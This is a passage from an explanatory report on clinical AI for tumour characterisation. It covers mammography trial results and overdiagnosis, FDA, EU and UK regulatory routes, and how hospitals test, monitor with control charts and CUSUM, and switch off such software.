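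The trial also only narrowly met its target. By the approximation above, two more interval cancers in the software group (84 instead of 82) would have raised the upper limit to about 1.21, too high to claim non-inferiority.

A ratio of 0.88 means that the interval cancer rate was 12% lower in the software group. But Femtech Insider's *ScreenPoint Medical's Breast AI Reduced Interval Cancers by 12% in Landmark Trial*, which reports claims by Transpara's maker, presents the difference as an effect of the software. Gommers and colleagues were more careful, saying that the study "was not powered to show superiority" (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact in Reducing*). If the true reduction were 12%, a trial would need about 1.2 million women for an 80% chance of showing it, roughly eleven times the number in MASAI.

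The same caution applies to the widely reported 27% fall in more aggressive types of interval cancer. The software group had 43 of these cancers and the control group had 59, and a rough confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.49 to 1.08. The result is encouraging, because these are the cancers that screening most needs to catch early, but it could be due to chance.

### More cancers found, and overdiagnosis

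Sensitivity rose by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.031). The investigators calculated it by dividing the cancers found at screening by all the cancers found, either at screening or in the interval afterwards:

With the software: 338 / (338 + 82) = 338 / 420 = 80.5%

Without it: 262 / (262 + 93) = 262 / 355 = 73.8%

Most of the improvement comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, since there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. In total, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers at the start, so the 65 extra diagnoses need an explanation.

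Some of the 65 may be due to chance. Others are probably slow-growing cancers that were also present in the control group but that nobody had yet found. Finding these early may help the women who have them. The rest may be overdiagnosed, meaning that they would never have caused harm. A woman with such a cancer may have surgery, radiotherapy or years of hormone treatment without benefit.

Overdiagnosis also makes a screening test look more sensitive, because every harmless cancer it finds counts as a success. If all 65 additional cancers were harmless and the investigators left them out, sensitivity in the software group would be 273 / 355, or 76.9%. This extreme assumption would remove more than half of the advantage over double reading. If the 65 were instead dangerous cancers that the control group's readers had missed, the calculation would understate the benefit, because the control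 group's total would not include them.

PRAIM gives more reason for concern. After adjustment, radiologists using the software found 1.4 cases of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) per 1,000 women, while those not using it found 0.8. DCIS is abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts. It can develop into invasive cancer, but in some women it never does, and doctors can't reliably tell which cases are safe to leave. Detection of invasive cancers rose only from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, an increase that could be due to chance. DCIS therefore made up more than half of the additional cancers. Radiologists using the software also found more low-grade invasive cancers and fewer high-grade ones.

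These figures don't prove overdiagnosis, since removing DCIS may prevent some invasive cancers later. The next screening round should help to settle the question. Radiologists should find fewer cancers among the same women if the software mainly brings diagnoses forward, but hardly fewer if the additional cancers were harmless. MASAI covered only one round, and Eisemann and colleagues had not yet counted interval cancers when they published.

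MASAI's results may not apply everywhere. Hall notes that the trial used one make of mammography equipment and one AI product, and that it recorded no data on race or ethnicity. All four sites were in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the United States one radiologist usually does, so a clinic there would save little reading by copying the Swedish arrangement. Its results without the software might also differ from those of the Swedish control group.

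MASAI has also not shown whether the software prevents deaths from breast cancer. The rate of interval cancers is a reasonable early sign because these cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. But most women with breast cancer survive for many years, so comparing deaths would take much longer follow-up and probably a larger trial. Such a trial is becoming harder to run in Sweden because many regions, according to Lund University, have begun to introduce AI-supported screening.

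## Getting a regulator's permission

Companies can sell software for tumour characterisation without running a randomised trial like MASAI. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must first accept that the software is safe and effective for its intended use. In the European Union, an independent assessor makes a similar judgement. The evidence a company needs depends mainly on the software's class, which reflects its purpose and the harm a wrong result could do. The clinician's role in the decision can also affect the class.

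### The American classes

The FDA divides medical devices into three classes. Class I covers simple products such as bandages, and class III covers the riskiest devices, which normally need full premarket approval. Class II devices must meet general rules on manufacturing and labelling, and usually "special controls", requirements that the FDA writes for that type of device. The FDA's *Product Classification* lists software that characterises suspicious lesions on scans as class II.

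A device of a new type starts in class III by default, even if its risk is modest. Its maker can ask for a lower class through a procedure called De Novo. If the FDA agrees, it authorises the device and writes special controls for the type. Makers of later products of that type can use a simpler route, the 510(k). They must show "substantial equivalence" to a product already on the market, known as the predicate. This means the new product must have the same intended use and be at least as safe and effective, though its technology may differ.

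Paige Prostate went through the De Novo pathway in 2021. Innolitics' *AI in the Pathology Lab* lists a competitor, Galen Second Read, which obtained 510(k) clearance in January 2025 under the rule created for Paige. ArteraAI Prostate, the prognostic test, went through De Novo in July 2025 and has a separate rule, because predicting the course of a cancer is a different intended use from finding it.

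Software that characterises lesions on scans has its own rule, which FDA (2020) traces to a De Novo decision of July 2017. Under the definition in eCFR's *§ 892.2060 Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, the software provides information about a lesion and the clinical user makes the decisions about diagnosis and care. A program that discharged patients without a clinician's review would not fit this definition, so its maker could not simply claim equivalence to a product that does.

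The special controls require the maker to show that clinicians perform better with the software than without it when they follow the instructions and use it for the intended patients. The maker must also report how accurate the software is on its own. The test set must include enough cases from important groups, such as different disease stages or types of scanner, to estimate performance in each. The label must describe the intended patients and users, the order of reading, any recommended training and the situations in which the software may fail. A hospital choosing a product can compare this information with its own patients and equipment.

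The equivalent rule for pathology, eCFR's *§ 864.3750 Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology*, requires a study of the intended users with and without the software. The FDA decides whether the results are acceptable, and the rule doesn't expressly require an improvement. The label must also state that the software is an adjunct, meaning an addition to the pathologist's complete examination of the slide.

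A clearance for "diagnosis" may cover less than the word suggests. The company announcement *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances* presents qCT Lung as cleared for both detection and diagnosis. The program finds lung nodules of 4 to 30 mm, measures them and describes their texture, calcification and spiky edges. These features help a doctor judge whether a nodule is malignant, but Qure.ai does not claim in the announcement that the program makes that judgement.

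### What the FDA accepted for Paige Prostate

Innolitics' *Paige Prostate* reproduces the FDA's decision summary, which shows what evidence was enough to authorise the first program of this type. In the main study, 16 pathologists looked at 527 biopsy slides, of which 171 contained cancer. For about half of the cancer slides, the investigators chose difficult cases, with tumours no larger than 0.5 mm. Each pathologist judged a slide unaided, then immediately again with the software's result. They could answer "cancer", "no cancer" or "defer", which meant asking for another stain, a further section of the tissue or a colleague's opinion.

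| Average answers on the 171 cancer slides | Unaided | With Paige Prostate |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 129.3 | 137.1 |
| Defer | 23.8 | 28.5 |
| No cancer (missed) | 18.0 | 5.4 |

The FDA counted "defer" as a positive answer, which is reasonable because a pathologist who defers will usually investigate further. Counted this way, sensitivity rose with the software from 89.5% to 96.8%, or 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 11.4). But most of the cancers that pathologists caught only with the software moved from "no cancer" to "defer", and the share of cancers that pathologists called cancer rose by only 4.6 points, from 75.6% to 80.2%. Specificity rose by 1.1 points, which could be due to chance.

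Two pathologists, whose sensitivity rose by 24 and 19 points, account for more than a third of the total improvement. The median improvement was 5.6 points. The two specialists in urological pathology gained an average of 2.9 points in sensitivity and lost 1.3 points in specificity. Some of the corrections may also have come simply from the pathologists looking again.

The FDA expected the benefit per patient to be "substantially lower" than 7.3%. A man having a prostate biopsy often has 12 to 14 samples taken, and a pathologist who misses cancer in one may find it in another. Suppose two samples contain cancer and the pathologist's misses are independent. A pathologist who misses 10.5% of cancerous samples without the software would miss both in about 1.1% of such men. With the software, the pathologist would miss 3.2% of cancerous samples, and would miss both in about 0.1% of such men.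 The software would therefore prevent a missed diagnosis in about 1% of these men, compared with 7.3% of men with cancer in only one sample.

One American centre diagnosed all the slides and scanned them on a single scanner, although laboratories at 156 other sites had prepared 56% of them. The investigators also excluded slides with blurring, folds or other scanning faults, so the test was less varied than the slides' origins suggest. In a separate test, the software alone raised false alarms on 3% of the benign slides prepared at that centre and 8% of those prepared elsewhere. The summary attributes the false alarms to blur, pen marks and other artefacts, which a busy laboratory can expect to see.

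Rescanning a slide could also change the result. Three operators, each using a different scanner, scanned the same 36 benign slides and 35 cancer slides. The software cleared all three scans for only 30 of the benign slides, but it flagged every scan of the cancer slides.

The FDA's 2021 authorisation of Paige Prostate covered only one make of scanner and one viewing program, and required the company to keep the tested version of the software locked. Pathologists must finish examining a slide and reach a provisional answer before they activate the software, which can then mark one suspicious spot but doesn't measure or grade cancer. In the English study, the software also suggested grades, and in the last phase pathologists could consult it at any time. The authorisation covers neither practice, so an American hospital could not rely on it to copy the English arrangement.

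The FDA said in its announcement that the software's adjunct role and the pathologist's professional evaluation reduce the risk from false results. The pathologist also knows the patient's history and can order more tests. This argument depends on a careful first reading, so it is weaker if pathologists leave doubtful spots for the software to catch, as one did in the English study.

### When a doctor's review is not enough to avoid regulation

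American law exempts some software that gives doctors recommendations. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the FDA's current guidance on decision support, lists four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals and patterns, must work from medical information, must support a health professional's decision, and must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation.

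Software that characterises tumours on scans or slides fails the first condition, however carefully a clinician reviews the result. So does software that looks for mutations in sequencing data. In the United States, a classifier like Sturgeon would probably fail too, because it analyses methylation patterns from a sequencer.

A program that summarises a radiologist's written findings and suggests a diagnosis might not need FDA review. The FDA says it does not intend to enforce device requirements for such a program if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate, a professional finalises the report and the program meets the other conditions. If the program also analyses the scan, it remains a regulated device. Two products used at the same tumour board could therefore face very different scrutiny, although a wrong recommendation from either could affect treatment.

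The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a new version on 29 January. Law firms disagree about how much changed. In *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026), Sheppard Mullin sees a significant shift in the agency's approach to digital health and notes that the FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software. In *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), Covington sees no fundamental deregulation. Covington's reading fits tumour images better, because software that analyses them is still a device.

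A separate FDA draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), recommends what makers of AI devices should submit and how they should manage risk throughout a product's life. The FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for the 2026 fiscal year.

### Approving changes in advance

Locked software is predictable, but its maker cannot correct a weakness or support a new scanner without further review. A predetermined change control plan allows some changes without a new submission. Yoo (2025), in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, dates the FDA's final guidance on these plans to August 2025.

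The maker describes the planned changes, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. The FDA reviews this plan together with the original product. For example, a company might plan to support a second scanner and promise to scan 500 slides on both machines. It could release the update only if sensitivity on the new scanner were no more than two percentage points lower than on the original. Adding a new function, such as grading, would normally require another submission because it changes the intended use.

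This saves time, but the plan's tests have to be strict enough. For example, if they use only large tumours, an update could pass even though it makes the software worse at finding small ones. Hospitals also need to know when an update arrives, because the published results may describe an older version.

### Testing the criticism of clearances

Critics say that many devices reach the market because they resemble earlier ones, with evidence drawn only from past cases. Clearance by resemblance, through the FDA's 510(k) route, is common. Innolitics' *April 2026* (2026) counted 26 AI devices that the FDA cleared this way that month and one that it authorised through De Novo.

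GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) reports on 1,430 authorisations up to December 2025. The FDA's radiology panel reviewed 1,094 of them and its pathology panel only nine. These figures cover all diseases, so they don't show how many of the devices are for cancer, and they don't measure the quality of the evidence.

In *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, Wu and colleagues examined 130 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of 2020 and found that 126 had only retrospective evaluations in their public summaries. Their audit covered all of medicine, and the FDA has authorised far more devices since. But RSNA, a society of radiologists, similarly wrote in 2026 that prospective trials remain relatively scarce and that developers have trained most imaging models on retrospective data alone.

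Equivalence to a predicate could allow standards to slip gradually. If each new product could be two percentage points less sensitive than the one before, the fifth successor could be ten points less sensitive than the original. The special controls for lesion software limit this risk by requiring every maker to show that its own product improves clinicians' performance.

The objection to retrospective evidence is harder to answer, because a reader study on past slides, like the one for Paige Prostate, cannot show whether patients do better. Computer-aided detection for mammograms also looked promising in early tests. The FDA's legal standard is "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, and for class II software it can accept a good reader study as enough, so a hospital should not treat clearance as proof that patients benefit.

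In October 2025, the radiology software company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt some products from 510(k) review, including software that characterises suspicious lesions. The American College of Radiology (ACR) explained that the exemption would let a maker with at least one cleared product launch a similar one without a submission, within certain limits and in exchange for monitoring after sale. The company argued in its petition that American radiology had an "innovation gap", according to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*.

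The FDA refused the exemption on 1 April 2026, and Carey describes its reasons in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The agency argued that one clearance does not show that a company can develop the next product competently, especially since testing a program that detects lesions differs from testing one that scores a lesion already found. It had also examined every 510(k) cleared under one product code over several years. It had put all of them on hold during review, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results, and many came from experienced makers. This is evidence that review finds faults, though it covers only one type of product and comes from the agency defending its own role.

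The petition also claimed that radiologists would readily notice harmful changes in the software by looking at the images. The FDA disagreed, because a clinician often doesn't know the true diagnosis when the software gives its answer. On a screening mammogram, for instance, a doctor cannot reliably tell a correct alarm from a false one without a biopsy.

This reply is consistent with the agency's reliance on the pathologist in its Paige decision. A pathologist can reject a wrong result on one slide by looking at the tissue, but noticing that sensitivity has fallen from 95% to 90% requires results from many patients whose diagnoses are known. Clinicians' review can therefore reduce the harm from individual errors, but it does not replace performance tests. The FDA suggested that makers use change plans to achieve some of what the petition wanted.

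### Generative AI and autonomy

Systems such as Pathology-o3, which describe parts of a slide in words, are harder to test because their answers can vary and the general-purpose models they are built on can change. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering basing its expectations on a device's clinical significance and autonomy. Under that approach, a program that drafts a description for a pathologist would need less evidence than one that issues the diagnosis.

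FDA (2026) compares the proposed evaluation, in which a device would undergo benchmark tests and then clinical confirmation, with the way doctors train and prove their competence. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the agency is asking whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That could bring useful products to patients sooner, but would expose some of them to the risk of errors that earlier testing might have found. The FDA invited comments until 19 October 2026, and its paper sets no new requirements.

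### The European Union

Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. EU guidance also considers how much the software determines the decision, so a program that advises a radiologist can be in a lower class than one that decides which patients can go home.

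Software that analyses tissue slides comes under a separate law, the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation, because the slides are made from samples taken from the body. This regulation puts tests for screening, diagnosing or staging cancer in class C, the second-highest of four classes, and a pathologist's review does not lower the class.

In the EU, makers of all but the lowest-risk devices apply to a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority, rather than to a central agency like the FDA. The notified body assesses the maker's quality system and the technical and clinical evidence. If satisfied, it issues a certificate, and the maker can put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the EU. The notified body continues to audit the maker after certification.

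The EU's AI Act adds further duties for high-risk AI, which includes any AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs assessment by a notified body. Most tumour characterisation software meets this definition. Article 14 requires makers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and override it or decide not to use the system.

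Article 14 doesn't require a clinician to review every result before it affects a patient. The Act explicitly requires two people to verify a result only for certain kinds of remote biometric identification. A device that clears some patients without a clinician's review could therefore comply if its design allowed staff to oversee the service effectively, though its maker would still need to justify its safety under device law.

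These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date, 2 August 2028, applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices.

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a separate reform that would move the two device regulations to a different part of the AI Act's annex. Most of the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14, would then no longer apply directly to medical devices, although the Commission could introduce similar requirements through device law. The European Parliament and the member states would have to agree to this change. A maker planning for 2028 therefore has to follow both laws, and a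 hospital cannot be sure that Article 14 will cover every device it buys.

### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in Great Britain under rules based on older EU directives. Manufacturers can self-certify many in vitro tests under these rules, including some that would need assessment by a notified body under the EU's newer law. Great Britain also accepts devices with a CE mark. The MHRA plans to classify more software as higher-risk, so more of it would need independent assessment. In 2025, the agency set up a national commission to recommend a new framework for AI in healthcare.

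The agency also runs the AI Airlock, which began in 2024. Companies, regulators and the NHS use it to work out how to test and monitor products that do not fit well under the existing rules. Taking part does not give a company permission to sell its product.

MHRA permission or a CE mark also doesn't oblige the NHS to buy a product. NICE separately judges whether a technology offers enough benefit for its cost compared with existing care. A product can therefore be legal to sell while NICE recommends only further research, as its committee first did with DERM.

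### Before sale and after it

| | Before sale | After sale |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The FDA reviews the evidence through 510(k) or De Novo | The maker reports serious injuries, deaths and certain malfunctions, and submits significant changes that no advance plan covers |
| European Union | A notified body assesses the quality system and the evidence | The maker monitors performance and reports serious incidents, and the notified body carries out audits |
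| Great Britain | An independent body assesses higher-risk devices, and makers declare compliance for many others | Stricter duties to monitor devices and report incidents have applied since June 2025 |
| NICE | No role in permission to sell | It can recommend use on condition that the company and hospitals collect more evidence |

The European rules give more weight to collecting evidence throughout a product's life. In the United States, the special controls for lesion software cover testing and labelling but do not require a study of patient outcomes after the product goes on sale. Incident reports only partly fill this gap, because a cancer that both the software and the clinician missed may come to light years later without anyone connecting it with the software. Hospitals therefore have to do some of the monitoring themselves.

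## Introducing the software in a hospital and monitoring it

A regulator clears a product on evidence that comes mostly from other hospitals. A hospital that buys the product still has to check that it works on local patients, with local scanners and stains, and that it keeps working.

The first step is to put someone in charge. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) advises NHS departments to make one person responsible for monitoring, with regular reports to the clinical director. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* gives decisions about each product to a governance group. A doctor who wants a product argues for it as its "clinical champion" but should not belong to the group, so that advocates do not judge their own proposals. Both documents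 cover imaging, so a pathology laboratory would have to add its own checks, for example on staining.

The person in charge needs a list of the software in use. Since October 2024, UK law has required one, with version numbers, for software that helps to interpret X-rays, CT scans and other images made with ionising radiation. The person in charge also compares each product's intended use with the department's patients. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends getting the supplier to confirm in writing which patients the software suits, because public documents often leave this out.

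The hospital then runs the software on its own past cases, a step called local acceptance testing. The American College of Radiology wants the hospital to agree beforehand what performance would be acceptable, since people who have already seen the results may lower the standard to fit them. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay* (2025), a framework for radiology departments, adds a limited trial before full use.

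Measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes about 139 cancers, more than some departments see in a year. The share of cases flagged is quicker to check because it requires no diagnoses. If the maker's data suggest the software should flag 20% of cases, it should flag about 17.5% to 22.5% of 1,000 recent cases. A result of 30% would mean the patients, the images or the threshold differ from those in the maker's tests.

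### How a software upgrade changed results in Scotland

Researchers found a large difference of this kind when they ran Mia, a commercial mammography program, on past screening examinations from NHS Grampian. Mia ranked the examinations well, with an AUC of 0.95, but at its maker's threshold it flagged nearly half of the women. Nobody had previously evaluated it on the model of mammography machine used there.

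The company used some of the examinations to set a local threshold. The researchers then noticed that the share of examinations flagged each month had jumped partway through the period, from 8–13% to 24–39%. The jump came at a different time on each of four machines and coincided each time with an upgrade to that machine's software, while Mia had not changed. The first human reader's recall rate stayed much the same, so radiologists would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

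The company then set separate thresholds for images made before and after the upgrade. The table covers the 45,444 examinations that the company had not used to set thresholds.

| | Women flagged | Cancers flagged, of 303 found at screening |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, maker's threshold | 48.3% | 298 |
| Mia, separate thresholds before and after the upgrade | 13.0% | 277 |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 |

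The new thresholds removed about 16,000 alarms but missed 21 cancers that the old ones had flagged. Even then, Mia flagged more than twice as many women as the first reader did. The Royal College of Radiologists cites this case as a warning and describes the software as in live use. In fact, the researchers ran it on stored images, so no woman was recalled because of it.

Few hospitals could have made this correction alone. The company needed examinations from 200 women with cancer, and then had to add 35 more cancers from after the upgrade because too few had accumulated. A hospital can ask the supplier for results from sites with the same machine and software version, but it should still check what share of its own examinations the software flags.

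Updating the classifier can also change results. Researchers ran two versions of one mammography program on the same women's examinations. The older version gave its highest score to 642 of 737 cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 689. The two versions barely differed on interval cancers. In a service where a second person reads the examinations with the highest score, such an update would change which women's examinations are read twice.

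The owner therefore needs to know about every update in advance, including updates the maker releases under a change plan that the regulator has already approved. A pathology laboratory can keep a fixed set of slides and rescan them after each change of scanner or software. For a change of stain, it can stain neighbouring sections of the same tissue by the old and new methods. Because both sets of scores come from the same patients, a difference between them cannot be due to a change in patient mix.

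### Planning for disagreement

The hospital also needs a written protocol for cases where the clinician and the software disagree. At the rate in the English prostate study, a department with 170 results a month would have about 63 disagreements to resolve. The acceptance test gives a local estimate, which the hospital can compare with the staff time available.

The protocol should settle:

- which disagreements need a second opinion, for example only those that could change treatment
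- who gives that opinion, and how quickly
- who signs the report if the disagreement remains
- what staff do when the software gives no result or stops working.

Staff should record the clinician's answer, the software's answer, the final diagnosis and the reason for any change. Without these records, the hospital cannot work out how often clinicians overruled the software or which of them was right.

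Staff have to be trained before the software goes live. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests letting them practise on cases where the software is wrong, away from real patients, so that they get used to overruling it. They should also learn its known weaknesses, such as missing lung nodules next to the mediastinum, the space between the lungs. The American College of Radiology encourages further training once the software has been in use for some time, when users will have found problems that the maker did not mention.

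### Early and late signals

Drift is a change in the software's performance after its introduction, caused by changes in patients, equipment or practice. The hospital can detect it directly by comparing the software's results with the true diagnoses, but some of these are not known until months or years later. Until then, the hospital has to rely on indirect signals.

| Signal | When it is available | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
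|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases flagged | The same day | A fault after a change of scanner, stain or software | A modest fall in sensitivity |
| Share of results overruled | When the clinician signs the report | Results that clinicians find less convincing than before | Wrong results that clinicians accept |
| Biopsy and surgery results | Days to months | False alarms and wrong grades | Cancers in patients who had no biopsy |
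| Interval cancers | Up to two or three years | Cancers missed at screening | Small changes at a single hospital |

The share of lesions that the software flags can change even when its accuracy has not. Software with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 flags 34% of lesions in a clinic where 20% are malignant. If the clinic starts to receive more serious referrals, so that 30% are malignant, the same software flags 41%. A fall in sensitivity, however, may barely change the share flagged. If sensitivity falls to 0.80 in the original clinic, the software misses twice as many cancers, but the share flagged falls only from 34% to 32%.

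*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study on chest X-rays, adjusted for patients' age and sex when calculating the share of X-rays flagged. This removes some misleading changes in that share, but it cannot account for every difference between patients, such as those caused by a new source of referrals.

When software clears patients and no clinician looks at their images, the hospital loses its usual audits of clinicians' reports. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists report a random selection of the cleared images. The sample has to be large to be reassuring, because even if radiologists find no missed cancers in 300 cleared cases, the true rate of missed cancers could still be as high as 1%.

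### A control chart

The number of overruled results varies from month to month by chance. A control chart helps the hospital decide when a change is too large to ignore. It plots the monthly number against limits calculated from a period when the software was working normally.

Suppose clinicians normally overrule 8% of 170 results a month:

Expected number = 170 × 0.08 = 13.6

Standard deviation = √(170 × 0.08 × 0.92) = 3.5

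Upper limit = 13.6 + (3 × 3.5) = about 24

A month with 25 or more overruled results should therefore trigger a review. If nothing has changed, chance alone would produce such a month only about once in 36 years. The hospital has to recalculate the limits when the number of results changes, because percentages vary more when there are fewer results.

An alarm shows that something has probably changed but not what. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, which applies these charts to medical software, recommends that clinicians, IT staff, statisticians and the developer look for the cause together. They might start with recent updates, then check whether the overruled results come mainly from one scanner, one clinician or one type of tumour. Someone also has to check whether the software was wrong in those cases, since a new clinician who wrongly overrules it would raise the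 number too.

The chart is slow to detect gradual changes. If the rate rises from 8% to 12%, clinicians will overrule about 20 results a month, and the number will reach 25 in only about one month in six. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* explains that a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is better suited to small, gradual changes. The hospital picks a reference number between the normal and the worrying level, here 17. Each month, it subtracts 17 from the number of overruled results and adds the difference to a running total, which it resets to zero if the total becomes negative.

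| Month | Overruled | Above or below 17 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | +2 | 2 |
| 2 | 21 | +4 | 6 |
| 3 | 20 | +3 | 9 |
| 4 | 22 | +5 | 14 |

With the alarm set at 12, the hospital would start a review in the fourth month, although no single month came near 25.

### When clinicians stop overruling

The most serious problem the chart can miss is that clinicians no longer notice the software's errors. This could happen if the software gets worse while clinicians check it less carefully, even if they are right every time they overrule it.

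| Per month | At first | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Results | 170 | 170 |
| Wrong results | 17 | 34 |
| Wrong results overruled | 14 | 14 |
| Wrong results accepted | 3 | 20 |

The chart would show 14 overruled results each month, even though the number of patients with a wrong result that nobody corrected rose from 3 to 20.

A lower limit helps only a little. Three standard deviations below the average is about 3, so the alarm would sound only if clinicians overruled two results or fewer in a month. If they halved their rate to 4%, it would sound in about 3% of months. A CUSUM for falling numbers would react sooner, but it would not show whether the fall came from growing experience or automation bias. The same doubt applies to the American radiologists who came to reject fewer positive results for lung clots.

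The hospital can check accepted results by asking a colleague who has not seen the software's answers to reread a random sample. In the example, a sample of 30 would contain, on average, fewer than one wrong result at first and about four a year later.

A chart of the whole department can also hide a local fault. If one scanner supplies a fifth of the cases and its overrule rate doubles, the department's monthly total rises by fewer than three overrules. The hospital should keep separate counts for each scanner and for important groups of patients, though small counts take longer to reveal a change.

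### Deciding when to switch it off

The hospital should write its rules for stopping before it introduces the software, while it can still easily work without it. Some faults justify stopping at once, such as results attached to the wrong patient or a sudden doubling of the share of cases flagged. For weaker signs of a problem, the Royal College of Radiologists suggests closer monitoring, a larger sample or temporary suspension. The owner needs the authority to suspend the software without waiting for the maker to agree.

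Stopping the software is harder when it has replaced some human work. In the Swedish screening trial, it cut readings by 44%. A service that had made the same cut and reduced its staff to match would have to do about 80% more readings as soon as it returned to ordinary double reading, so it needs a plan for finding readers, perhaps at neighbouring hospitals. Staff also have to recheck patients whose results came after the fault began, which is possible only if the hospital has stored the software version with each result.

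A hospital may also stop using software that works as intended but brings no benefit. Computer-aided detection for mammograms would have been a candidate.

### Registries, audits and incident reports

Hospitals can detect some problems sooner by pooling their results. The American College of Radiology (2024) launched Assess-AI, a registry that collects the software's results and anonymised radiology reports. According to the College's guidance for participants, language models extract the radiologist's finding from each report so that the registry can compare it with the software's result. Each site can then track its rate of agreement over time and compare it with other sites' rates. AuntMinnie's *SIIM* reports that 26 health systems with 171 facilities had enrolled by June 2026.

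The registry offers little help with tumour characterisation so far. The American College of Radiology's 2026 list of uses includes brain haemorrhage, lung clots, fractures and breast density, but not deciding whether a growth is malignant. The registry also compares the software's results with the radiologist's report rather than with a biopsy, so a wrong result that the radiologist accepts counts as agreement.

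The College already recognises sites that have a governance group, an inventory and local testing. Full accreditation is still in development, and the College's council is expected to approve it in spring 2027, according to AuntMinnie. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a voluntary certificate for responsible use of AI in June 2026 (HIT Consultant, 2026). Its standards include monitoring. Such a certificate shows that a hospital has procedures, but not that a particular classifier is accurate.

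National audits can detect much smaller increases in interval cancers than local audits can. At the rate in the Swedish trial's control group, a service that screens 20,000 women a year would have about 35 interval cancers. The three-standard-deviation rule would trigger a review only if the number rose above 53, an increase of about 50%. A national programme that screens two million women could detect an increase of about 5%, but it would need a record of which software version, if any, had assessed each woman's images.

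Staff should also report individual incidents, including near misses. The Royal College of Radiologists tells NHS departments to use both the hospital's own reporting system and the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, whether or not the supplier is involved. But staff report few problems with medical devices, and *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* warns against relying on these reports to find errors.

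### How many hospitals monitor

The largest recent survey had fairly encouraging results, but it covered a different kind of software. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from American hospitals that used predictive AI in their electronic records, for example to estimate which patients might be readmitted. In 2024, 79% said they had evaluated or monitored at least some of it after introduction, and 58% said they did so for all or most of it. Another 18% did not know. About half of the invited hospitals replied, usually through a senior IT manager, and those that monitor their software may have been more willing to answer.

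The evidence on imaging is older and less encouraging. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) describes a 2022 survey in which users differed widely in how they assessed and monitored their software. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) cites another 2022 survey, in which 58% of 185 respondents did not compare the software's accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis.

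Chow and colleagues also interviewed 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe in 2024. Those who monitored their software mostly compared its past results with radiology reports by hand, and few used statistical methods such as control charts. Their main difficulties were too little staff time and uncertainty about how to monitor so many different products. Experience is limited even at large centres. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology algorithms developed there and notes that few other hospitals have published practical accounts.

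AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief* reports that 75% of UK radiology departments used AI in 2025, but that the software had not reduced radiologists' overall workload, partly because introducing and monitoring it takes time. A department that buys software to relieve a staff shortage may therefore have few people free to monitor it.

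## Keeping the clinician's check effective

Monitoring can show a hospital that a classifier has become less accurate, but the hospital relies on the reviewing clinician to catch an error in an individual patient's result. That review can become a formality even when everyone follows the protocol.

### How a check becomes nominal

One cause of a weaker check is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A pathologist who reads "grade 3" on the screen before examining the slide may only look for reasons to accept or reject grade 3. Without the suggestion, she would have worked out the grade from the glands, nuclei and dividing cells.

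Time pressure adds to this, because accepting a result can take one click, while overruling it means looking again, perhaps ordering another stain, and often writing down a reason.

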